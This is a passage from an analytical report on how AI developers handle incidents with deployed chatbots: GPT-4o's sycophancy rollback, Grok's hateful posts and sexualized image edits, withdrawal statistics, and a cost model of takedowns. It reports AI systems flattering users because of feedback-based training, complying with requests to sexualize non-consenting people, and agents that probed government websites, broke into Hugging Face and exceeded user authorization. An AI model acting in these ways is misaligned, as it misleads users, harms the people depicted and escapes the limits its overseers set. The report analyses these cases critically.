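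ChatGPT's model was also encouraging users' anger and urging them towards impulsive actions, which OpenAI said raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

#### How the training went wrong

OpenAI published its fullest explanation on May 2. To produce an update, it starts with a base model and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores each answer on several reward signals, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts shapes the model's personality.

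The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To see how that can happen in a simplified case with two signals, suppose an answer's total score is aP + bU, where P is its score on the primary signal, U is its score from user feedback, and a and b are the weights OpenAI gives them. A flattering answer scores higher than a frank one whenever b times its advantage in U is larger than a times its disadvantage in P. Before the update b was zero, so a flattering answer with a lower P always scored lower overall. Once b is large enough, training favors flattery, even though the primary signal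 and its weight haven't changed.

The update was also meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspected that those changes had contributed to the sycophancy too. It had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general. When OpenAI removed the update, it had a plausible theory of the fault but had not yet isolated a cause it could remove on its own.

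#### The tests OpenAI lacked

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's skills and behavior, had experts talk to the model, tested it for safety, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the old version. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the automated tests and the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

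OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related issues, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company's safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the users in this case were not malicious.

The trial with real users had a subtler weakness. OpenAI says it judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in the trial because of that fault. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the measurements over the expert testers.

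#### Why OpenAI went back to the old version

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began the rollback on Monday. Willison read the prompt change as a temporary measure during the rollback. Comments by Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, support that reading. A few hours after the rollback, she told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt a tool to steer something as nuanced as disagreeing gracefully, and that OpenAI was relying more on changes in training.

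ChatGPT stayed up throughout, so OpenAI fixed the product in place, but it did so by withdrawing the April 25 version of GPT-4o from all ChatGPT users, as Microsoft had withdrawn Tay. OpenAI's users hardly noticed an interruption because the company had an acceptable older model to give them, whereas Microsoft had no earlier version of Tay to restore.

A rollback can therefore suggest that a company doubts it can repair the newer version. OpenAI's actions fit this fairly well, since it adjusted the prompt and then replaced the model anyway, without a finished repair. But a company that was certain it could retrain the model within a week would probably have rolled it back too, because a rollback took only a day and spared users the wait. The rollback shows only that OpenAI did not want to leave the faulty version running with an amended prompt.

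It is hard to tell whether the sycophancy came back. OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced", which compares it only with the faulty one. OpenAI also admitted that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April, so the older version may well have had a milder form of the same fault. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model was so bad at flattery. A model that flattered more skillfully might not set off a public reaction.

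OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes offer new models to volunteers first. It had already said in its first statement that it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when it used feedback in training. Most of these measures make the company more likely to catch a similar fault before release, though it expected to keep discovering subtle problems through real use.

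### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Like Tay, it replies to people in public under its developer's name. On July 8, 2025, it began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI had installed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and noticed the posts the next morning. Its first statement, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes, said that the company was deleting the posts and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That evening it stopped the account from replying, 16 hours after the update had gone live. Users could still talk to Grok in private, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic,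 extremist content*. xAI had shut down the function that was doing the most public damage and kept the model itself in service.

Late on July 11, xAI apologized and gave a detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. The update had accidentally brought back some old instructions. xAI ran experiments, including ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see what effect it has, and identified three passages as responsible. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Together they led Grok to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. xAI removed the old code, said it had restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse,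 and published the new system prompt.

On this account, the fault lay in text that xAI could delete, which is about the easiest kind of fault to fix. Musk gave a less reassuring account the next day, in a post that Maginative quotes. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model, the underlying model that xAI trains before adding instructions, to be much better.

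Both could be right. The instructions may have triggered the posts, with the model drawing on material from its training. In that case, deleting the instructions would stop these posts, but different wording from xAI or a user could trigger similar ones. The ablations are good evidence about the trigger, although xAI reported only its conclusions. They don't test how the model would respond to untried instructions.

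After the account resumed, Grok posted that it had "exterminated" the bug. This is not evidence of a repair, since a chatbot would post much the same thing whether or not the fix had worked. Six months later, outside researchers reported that Grok's image generator was producing Nazi and Islamic State imagery. But the image generator is a different function, so their report doesn't show that the July fix had failed.

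### Grok's sexualized image edits

The second Grok incident began in the last days of 2025, when people on X discovered that they could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to remove the clothing, and that Grok would post the result publicly. Grok generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between December 31 and January 8, according to The New York Times (2026). That was about fourteen times the 311,762 it had generated in the nine days before posts by Musk drew users to the feature.

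AI Forensics, a European research group that investigates online platforms, analyzed more than 20,000 of these images. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% contained people in minimal clothing, most of them apparently women, and that 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. The second figure is approximate because the group used another AI model to estimate ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

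X did not change Grok at first. On January 3, after nearly a week of protest, the company blamed the people who had written the prompts and reminded them that it could suspend their accounts, Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Suspending accounts deals with misuse one person at a time, so it was poorly suited to a tool that was producing hundreds of thousands of images a day and would fill the same request for the next user.

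X first restricted the tool on January 8, when it limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. The Times found that this significantly reduced the number of images, but anyone willing to pay could still generate them. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Nolan (2026) quotes critics who called the step "insulting" and "not effective". X reasoned that abusers would find it harder to hide among paying users. The measure therefore discouraged abuse but did not make Grok any less likely to comply with abusive requests.

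On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for subscribers or anyone else. X would also stop users from generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal, both through the account and through the version of Grok inside X. The wording quoted by DW did not cover the version inside X in other countries, or Grok's separate website and app anywhere.

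#### What outsiders found afterwards

Independent tests soon followed, with mixed results because they examined different parts of the system. The situation improved on X itself, where AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that the share it was monitoring had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14 and concluded that X had introduced some safeguards. The drop had already happened by the day of the announcement, so the new block can't fully explain it.

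The block also had gaps at first. On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that people could still use Grok on X to undress someone in a photograph. The restrictions made much less difference away from the public account. AI Forensics found that the website and app would produce full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than the images on X, and on January 19 it was still finding pictures of people it suspected were minors. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported on a mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of the user-generated content showed nudity or sexual activity. The analysis sampled content that people had chosen to make, so it doesn't show how often Grok refused.

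Reuters measured refusals more directly. Nine of its reporters submitted photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked Grok to put the people in sexualized or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the subject had not agreed, and sometimes added that the person was shy or had survived abuse. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28, after Reuters had asked the company for comment.

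Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change in policy or chance. With so few requests, a gap this large would turn up about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Grok failed to produce the requested picture 24 times, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it returned an error, gave no reply or produced a picture of somebody else.

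The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all refused every time. When Meta withdrew Galactica, no developer knew how to stop a language model from making things up, but in January 2026 at least three of xAI's competitors could make their models refuse these requests. The gaps in X's fix therefore reflect how much the company had decided to block more than what was technically possible. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which may partly explain the gaps.

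Rather than wait, several governments, including Malaysia's and Indonesia's, blocked Grok, PBS reported. People there lost access to the whole chatbot, although X had never withdrawn it. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X's announcement of January 14. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, lists the case as open, with no finding yet on whether X broke the law. In early December, Vergnolle was still waiting for the Commission's decision.

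In June 2026, five months after the announced fix, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still carried explicit AI-generated images. This shows that xAI was not removing such material reliably. It is weaker evidence that Grok would still generate such images, since people may have made them before the fix.

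### Comparing the fixes

Grok's two incidents should be listed separately in any comparison of these cases. In July 2025 a set of instructions led it to write hateful posts, and xAI removed the instructions. Six months later its image generator did what users asked when it should have refused. Nothing xAI did about the first problem could have prevented the second, so the second incident does not show that the first fix failed. X did fail to stop the image abuse in January 2026, when it announced several measures and testers found the abuse continuing after each one.

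| Case | Layer of the fix | Time to first action | Did the failure come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | None at first; later the weights, in a retrained version | No immediate change; Meta defended the demo after 3 days | It continued at a low rate; the retrained version did better in Meta's own tests |
| Bing chat, February 2023 | Feature restriction: length of conversations | 10 days after launch | Unclear; Microsoft relaxed the limit within weeks |
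| Gemini, February 2024 | Feature restriction: no images of people | About 3 weeks after launch, in the week the pictures spread | Not possible while the function was off |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | System prompt, then rollback of the model version | 2 days after the full release | OpenAI removed the extreme form; a milder one may have predated the update |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Pause in public replies, then removal of instructions | 16 hours after the update | Unclear |
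| Grok's image edits, January 2026 | Limit to paying users, then blocks on edits and by country | About 8 days after the surge began | Yes, mainly outside the public account on X |

The times in the table start from different events, so they can't be used to rank the companies by speed. Bing's ten days run from the product's launch and include a quiet first week, while xAI's 16 hours run from the update that caused the fault. Counting from when staff first learned of each problem would be fairer, but only OpenAI and xAI have said roughly when that was.

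The last column depends heavily on how much outsiders tested each system. The one clear "yes" is for Grok's image generator, which they tested most. Journalists and researchers kept testing it because the pictures were harmful and often illegal, and regulators wanted to know whether the fix had worked. Nobody had the same reason to keep checking in January 2024 whether Bing would still profess love to users. An "unclear" in the table may therefore mean that a fix worked perfectly or that it failed without anybody noticing.

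The table also can't show which layer is the best place for a fix, because each company was fixing a different fault. A limit on conversation length suited Bing's problem but would have done nothing about Grok's, which a single request could trigger.

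## Whether takedowns have become rarer, and whether they now happen before release

Judging by ten well-known incidents, developers have almost stopped withdrawing AI systems. Of the five incidents from 2022 or earlier, three ended in a withdrawal (Tay, Lee Luda and Galactica), while Microsoft kept Zo running and Meta did the same with BlenderBot 3. In all five later incidents, which involved Bing, Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok (twice), the developer kept the product running.

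Ten cases are too few to establish that withdrawals have become rarer, even though three of the five earlier cases ended in withdrawal and none of the five later ones did. If the three withdrawals had fallen among the ten cases at random, all three would have been in the earlier group about one time in twelve. Adding one more case weakens the pattern. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline after the chatbot gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Counting Tessa among the later cases, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

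### What a count would need

A researcher testing for a shift would need a list of incidents compiled without regard to how they ended, and a rule for classifying the outcomes that separates withdrawing a whole system from removing one feature and treats short suspensions consistently.

The count of takedowns also needs a denominator. Suppose that 100 chatbots are open to the public in one year, ten have a serious incident, and developers withdraw five of those ten. Some years later there are 10,000 chatbots, 500 have a serious incident, and developers withdraw 50 of those. There are now ten times as many takedowns, but the share of serious incidents that end in one has fallen from 50% to 10%. That share, rather than the number of takedowns, bears on developers' confidence, and calculating it requires a reliable count of incidents. Calculating the share of all deployed systems that are taken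 down would require a count of those systems, and no public register lists them all.

### What the incident databases contain

The best-known list of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which a nonprofit compiles mainly from news coverage. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives a much larger number for the same month because it counts reports, and one incident can have dozens.

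The AI Incident Database tags responses to incidents, but the tags don't solve the coding problem. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* reserves the term for an official public response from an organization or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found tagged responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. Of the tagged reports, 97% did not meet the definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or a company's remark to a journalist. Richards and colleagues found just five official responses, including Peter Lee's post about Tay and Google's statement about Gemini's pictures.

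The AI Incident Database's "Responded" label is still unreliable. Editors applied it to *Incident 1604*, which covers the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, but one of the responses they list comes from Hugging Face, the victim. Readers have to open the individual reports to find out what OpenAI did.

Several researchers have themselves coded the responses. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) and *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) both used AIAAIC, another repository of incidents drawn largely from the news. Popchanovska and colleagues combined the AIID and AIAAIC with a third database, run by the OECD. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, worked through the AIID to find out what, if anything, had stopped each system.

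| Study | Incidents | Category closest to withdrawal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 from AIAAIC, up to December 2024 | Permanent or long-term discontinuation of a product, feature or dataset | 47 (4.4%) |
| *To Build or Not to Build?* | AIAAIC cases, 2016 to 2025 | Abandonment of an AI system at any stage | 91, of which 77 came after deployment |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 6,893 records from three databases | Any restriction on a system, a feature or its use | 19.5% to 25.2%, depending on the database |
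| Perez | 1,213 from the AIID, 2003 to 2026 | Any stop, whether by a company, a platform, a court, a government or an automatic cutoff | About 20% |

The results range from 4% to 25% mostly because the categories differ. Two studies used the same repository, but one counted 47 discontinuations and the other 77 abandonments after deployment. They covered slightly different years and also used different criteria. *To Build or Not to Build?* left out systems that a company had updated or reintroduced, a rule that would presumably exclude Lee Luda. Xiao and colleagues count the end of Tay and the end of a single photo filter in FaceApp as the same kind of event.

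Xiao and colleagues come closest to comparing withdrawal with repair. They found design changes in 112 incidents, more than twice the number of discontinuations. AI companies accounted for 109 of the design changes and 39 of the discontinuations, so on this evidence they are nearly three times as likely to change a system as to end it. The most common response by far was a public statement, found in 541 incidents.

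These figures are rough because a language model coded the incidents. It agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample. Discontinuations are a small category, so even a modest error rate can badly distort their count. If the model wrongly recorded a discontinuation in 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 47 would be false.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two models from rival companies code every incident separately. He used six codes for what stopped the system, one of which is a private decision such as a developer's withdrawal of a product. About 80% of the incidents had no stop of any kind, so developers' withdrawals can account for at most about a fifth. The two models chose the same code 80% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Perez also reports a measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, that corrects for luck:

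κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement that chance would produce. With κ at 0.46 and P_o at 0.80, P_e is about 0.63. Most incidents fall into the "no stop" group, so two coders would often agree even if they were guessing.

Perez also asked why stoppable systems weren't stopped. For informational harms, the kind that chatbots usually cause, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, not the technical means. The low rate of stops therefore doesn't mean that the systems were hard to switch off. But his six codes don't separately record fixes made while a system is running, so his totals cannot show how often developers repaired systems instead of withdrawing them.

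No published study appears to track withdrawals of whole systems year by year, separately from other restrictions. The totals suggest that withdrawal has been an uncommon response throughout the period the databases cover, but they do not show whether it has become rarer.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Tay is famous partly because Microsoft took it down. A takedown makes a better story than a filter update, and people now remember Tay more readily than XiaoIce, which Microsoft never withdrew. Studies can have the same bias. *The Fall of an Algorithm* analyzes 40 cases and describes a common path from the discovery of a harm to the "death" of the algorithm. This is useful for understanding how campaigns succeed, but the study includes only systems that organizations abandoned, so it cannot show how often abandonment happens.

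By contrast, a company can quietly drop an unsuccessful AI feature in a routine update without explaining why, and no journalist will write about it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found a lack of incident reporting from AI developers and the organizations that use their systems. The AI Incident Database (AIID) also depends on a handful of people. In Richards and colleagues' study, one of its most active contributors said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

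Even public takedowns can go uncounted. Popchanovska and colleagues used one article per entry, usually the first one linked to the incident, so they could miss a withdrawal that came later. Their automated coding also missed some restrictions that the articles mentioned. The publisher Red Ventures paused AI-written articles at its news site CNET after readers found errors in them, but neither of the two CNET records received the label for restrictions. A record about ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his sons received that label because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended its AI news summaries in the UK.

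If people forget the early systems that stayed up, and nobody records the small ones that disappear today, takedowns will seem to have declined more than they have. The effect of unreported patches is harder to predict, since companies were presumably making them in 2016 as well.

The biggest distortion probably comes from comparing demos with flagship products. Suppose that developers withdraw half of the demos that have a serious incident but only 5% of the flagship products, and that these rates never change. If demos make up 80% of the famous incidents in the early period, the overall withdrawal rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%, or 41%. If they make up 20% in the later period, the rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. The overall rate falls by about two thirds even though developers treat each kind of product the same way as before.

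Those percentages are invented, but the mix of systems has changed. Tay and Galactica were experiments, whereas Bing, Gemini and ChatGPT were central to their companies' plans. A fair test would compare earlier demos with later ones, and it would probably find that companies still take demos down.

### Takedowns after 2022

Around the start of November 2025, Google removed Gemma, a family of models with published weights, from AI Studio, its website for developers to try out models. Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, had complained to Google that Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions on the site, which it had never intended, and that developers could still use the model through the API.

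Google therefore closed one route of access and left the model in service, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. The case closely resembles Galactica's, in which a model also made up facts and the company closed a public website while specialists kept their access. Google chose the same remedy three years later, even though methods for correcting models had improved.

The resemblance also makes the early record less striking. If Gemma's removal is coded as only the loss of one route of access, consistency might require coding Galactica's the same way. That would leave two withdrawals among the five early cases, and if withdrawals were distributed at random, both would fall in that group more than one time in five. There is still a reason to treat Galactica and Gemma differently, because most people had encountered Galactica only through its demo, whereas AI Studio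 was a secondary route to Gemma.

Other organizations have taken down whole products since 2022. The charity behind Tessa withdrew it in 2023, and OpenAI withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text the same year. Even ChatGPT went offline for part of a day in March 2023, after a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug was in ordinary code, not the model, and OpenAI's engineers could fix it within hours. A company may be more willing to take down a flagship product when it is confident of a quick repair.

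These cases show that developers still withdraw AI systems, though they may now rarely withdraw a flagship product because of how its model behaves. Even if so, that doesn't show that companies used to act differently, because there were hardly any such products before 2022.

### Decisions before release in 2026

In the last week of September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its newest models and abandoned the release of a finished one, and Google withheld its most powerful model from the public. If developers now catch dangerous faults before launch, they may need to withdraw fewer models afterwards.

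OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On September 28 it confirmed that it would not do so, because internal testing had found that the model did not meet its safety standards, AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was much better than its predecessors at completing tasks, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive and had more trouble staying within what users had authorized.

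The decision is better described as a cancellation than as a delay, the term Ortutay (2026) uses in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, because OpenAI turned to improving later models. It released one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The pause in training came two days before the cancellation. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. It had already paused training once, in July. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Like Lee when he set a condition for bringing back Tay, OpenAI gave no test that an outsider could apply. It added that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

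On September 30, Google said it would release Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users for now. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes it as the company's most powerful model.

#### Why these were not withdrawals

OpenAI had no customers using GPT-6.1 Astra, and Google had never released Argon to the public, so neither company took anything away from its users. They still bore the cost of training and had to postpone sales, but they did not face the angry users and broken applications that make a flagship product hard to withdraw.

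Microsoft and Meta learned what was wrong with Tay and Galactica from people online, whereas OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through its own tests. Cancelling Astra is consistent with OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o episode, to treat problems with a model's honesty as a reason to block a launch.

The training pauses are harder to classify. A model in training has no customers, but it can still do damage. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test, and they included one that OpenAI had not yet released. Cancelling a launch would not have prevented that attack. If a model causes harm during development or testing, pausing that work is the nearest equivalent to switching off Tay, so in this respect the pauses resemble withdrawals more than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does.

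#### Whether the practice is new

Companies held back models long before 2026. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse.

Incident databases are little help in judging whether companies now cancel more systems before release. MIT's overview of recorded incidents classes only 2% as having happened before deployment. Of the 91 abandoned systems in *To Build or Not to Build?*, about 5% were dropped as proposals and another 5% as pilots. Low shares are to be expected in lists of harms that reached the news, because a model cancelled before release usually harms nobody, so there is nothing to report.

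The same study also surveyed people who design, develop or deploy AI, with different results. The 28 usable responses described 40 systems, 12 of which the organization had abandoned during development. Respondents said another five should have been abandoned but went ahead. The sample is tiny and the survey asked specifically about abandonment, so 12 out of 40 is not an estimate for the industry. Still, the responses suggest that organizations drop many systems without the public hearing of them. The change in 2026 may partly be that companies began to announce such decisions.

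Developers had reasons to announce cancelled or delayed releases. Perez notes that earlier in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and a cancelled launch showed that OpenAI meant it. Governments can also cause delays. In June, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest because the US government asked it to.

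#### What the decisions suggest about later repair

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company had some doubt about relying on repairs after launch, at least for the faults it had found. If it had been sure it could correct any fault later, it would have had less reason to hold the model back. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery almost at once, but deception is harder for them to report because a misled user may not know that anything is wrong. An agent that exceeds its authority may also do something that no rollback can undo, such as deleting files or breaking into another company's network.

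OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that it doubted its patches than it first appears, because it had a better model on the way and released it within about two months. Even a company with great faith in its patches might prefer to wait that long and start from a sounder model. But OpenAI did put its effort into later models instead of launching Astra behind extra filters, which suggests it had more confidence in training a new model than in containing a flawed one.

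Google took a middle course with Argon by releasing it to selected users first. This let Google learn from real use, as Lee had said developers must, while exposing far fewer people to any fault. Google could also expect to find and correct problems more easily among users it knew. Anthropic had similarly given only a small group the less restricted counterpart of Claude Fable 5 in June. Google's restriction implies that it trusted its ability to correct the model on a small scale but was not yet willing to rely on that ability with the whole public. A gradual release is also easier to reverse than a full launch, because the company can stop admitting users without taking the model away from anyone.

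## What a decision to keep a system running reveals about confidence

Microsoft withdrew Tay because it doubted that it could prevent the next attack. OpenAI kept ChatGPT up while it dealt with the flattery in GPT-4o. It is tempting to conclude from such cases that developers have become surer of their repairs. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers withdraw a system when they doubt that they can fix it in place.
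2. Developers now withdraw systems less often after an incident.
3. Therefore developers now have less doubt about their fixes.

Neither the famous cases nor the published counts establish that withdrawals have become rarer. Even a clear decline would show that developers had become more confident only if doubt always led to withdrawal. If developers sometimes keep a system running despite their doubts, withdrawals could become rarer simply because developers do this more often.

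Some developers have kept systems running despite their doubts. Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online while describing safety as an open problem, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT knowing it had no good way to stop the chatbot from making things up. Companies also withdraw systems they know how to repair, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT after a software bug in March 2023.

### A model of the decision

A simple model shows how a developer's costs affect its choice. The model is the author's illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

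Suppose that a developer discovers a fault in a system and can either patch it in place or withdraw it. If it keeps the system up, it bears a harm H before the patch is ready, and a further loss L if the patch fails. Let p be the developer's own probability that the patch will work, whether that means removing the behavior or only limiting the damage. The expected cost of keeping the system up is then:

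H + (1 − p)L

Withdrawing the system costs C, which includes lost revenue and the disruption to customers. The model assumes that withdrawal ends in a sound fix, so there is no further loss to add. Keeping the system up is cheaper when H + (1 − p)L is less than C, which rearranges to:

p > 1 − (C − H)/L

The right-hand side is a threshold. A developer that wants to minimize its costs keeps the system running if its confidence in the patch is above the threshold and withdraws the system if its confidence is below.

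Let H be 5 and L be 100. If the developer would lose 10 by withdrawing the system, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%, so it needs to be nearly certain of its patch to keep the system running. If it would lose 85 by withdrawing, the threshold is 1 − 80/100, or 20%. A developer that gives its patch a 25% chance of working would then keep the system running, because it would expect to lose 80 that way and 85 by withdrawing. If it would lose more than 105 by withdrawing, it would keep the system running even if it were sure that the patch would fail.

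ChatGPT has far more users than Tay had, but size alone does not lower the threshold. If a product has a thousand times as many users, and C, H and L are all a thousand times larger, (C − H)/L stays the same. The company loses more by withdrawing a popular product, but a fault in that product also harms more people. For the threshold to fall, the cost of withdrawal has to rise relative to the harm, which could happen if each user came to depend more on the product.

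The threshold also depends on whose harm the developer counts. When Grok undressed people in photographs, they bore most of the harm, and X had to count it only as far as its conscience, the law or its reputation required. If a developer counts only half the harm, H falls to 2.5 and L to 50. With C at 10, the threshold drops from 95% to 85%, although the developer is no better at repairing the system.

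#### When withdrawal does not end in a sound fix

Microsoft worked on Tay for a week, accidentally switched it back on and had to take it down again. Withdrawal can also leave some of the risk in place. Meta, for example, closed the Galactica demo but left the weights available. *AI Debris* (2026) examines the risks that remain after organizations withdraw failed AI systems and recommends formally assigning responsibility for those risks.

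To allow for this, let q be the probability that the slower repair during a withdrawal works, and suppose that a failure after the relaunch also costs L. The threshold becomes:

p > q − (C − H)/L

With C at 10 and q at 90%, the threshold falls from 95% to 85%. The developer is comparing a quick repair with a slow one. If it has no confidence in either, withdrawing the system gains it little unless it is willing to keep the system offline permanently. This may be partly why OpenAI kept ChatGPT running, since a few months offline would probably not have stopped it from making things up.

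The losses from withdrawing a system grow with each day it is offline, so confidence in a quick fix can also reduce the expected losses from a withdrawal. Greater confidence can therefore lead to more short withdrawals, like ChatGPT's in March 2023, as well as more patches to running systems.

### What an outsider can infer from a patch

People outside the company can see what it does but not how confident it is. The more often a developer with doubts would also have patched the system, the less they can learn about the company's confidence from a patch.

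Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a developer is confident or doubtful. If withdrawal is cheap, confident developers might patch 95% of the time and doubtful ones only 20%. After seeing a patch, the outsider should put the probability that the developer is confident at:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 83%

If withdrawal is expensive, doubtful developers might patch 80% of the time. Using 80% instead of 20% in the calculation raises the outsider's estimate only slightly, from 50% to 54%.

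A withdrawal reveals more about a developer's confidence than a decision to keep the system running. With the same figures, a withdrawal lowers the probability that the developer is confident to about 6% when withdrawal is cheap and 20% when it is expensive. A developer that takes down a valuable product probably has serious doubts about a quick fix, but leaving the product up doesn't rule out such doubts.

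The same figures show that a trend towards fewer withdrawals doesn't necessarily mean developers have become more confident, because withdrawal may have become more expensive instead. If half of all developers are confident throughout but withdrawal goes from cheap to expensive, the share of incidents that end in withdrawal falls from 42.5% to 12.5%. The share falls by the same amount if withdrawal stays cheap and the proportion of confident developers rises from 50% to 90%.

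### Other reasons to keep a system running

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues cited Tay and Galactica as evidence that shutdown was not an uncommon response to a malfunctioning AI model. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within 16 hours and Meta had withdrawn Galactica within three days, before many people could come to depend on either system. But O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once many other applications relied on them. They expected the problem to get worse as more people adopted AI models and used them for more sensitive work. Customers and shareholders would then press companies to keep their models available, and regulators might too.

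Every later incident except Bing's happened after this warning, and in all four the developer kept the product running. That fits the prediction, but dependent customers are only one possible explanation.

| Explanation | Effect in the model | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent customers | C rises relative to H and L | Developers withdraw a demo more readily than an established product with the same fault |
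| Revenue and competition | C rises relative to H and L | Developers withdraw more readily if their rivals have to stop too |
| An earlier version to fall back on | Removing the faulty version costs little | Developers roll back bad updates but withdraw systems that have no acceptable earlier version |
| Finer tools | H falls, at much less than the full cost of withdrawal | Small restrictions become common, even for faults that developers once ignored |
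| Milder harms | H and L fall relative to C | Developers withdraw systems again when the faults are dangerous |
| More confidence in repairs | p rises | Developers still withdraw systems with faults they can't repair, even valuable ones |

A company may keep a system running because customers depend on it. This explanation fits Google's handling of Gemma well, since the company kept the API that developers' software relied on. It fits ChatGPT less well, since OpenAI left it up from its first days, when hardly anyone depended on it. Dependence can also be a good reason to keep a system up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths.

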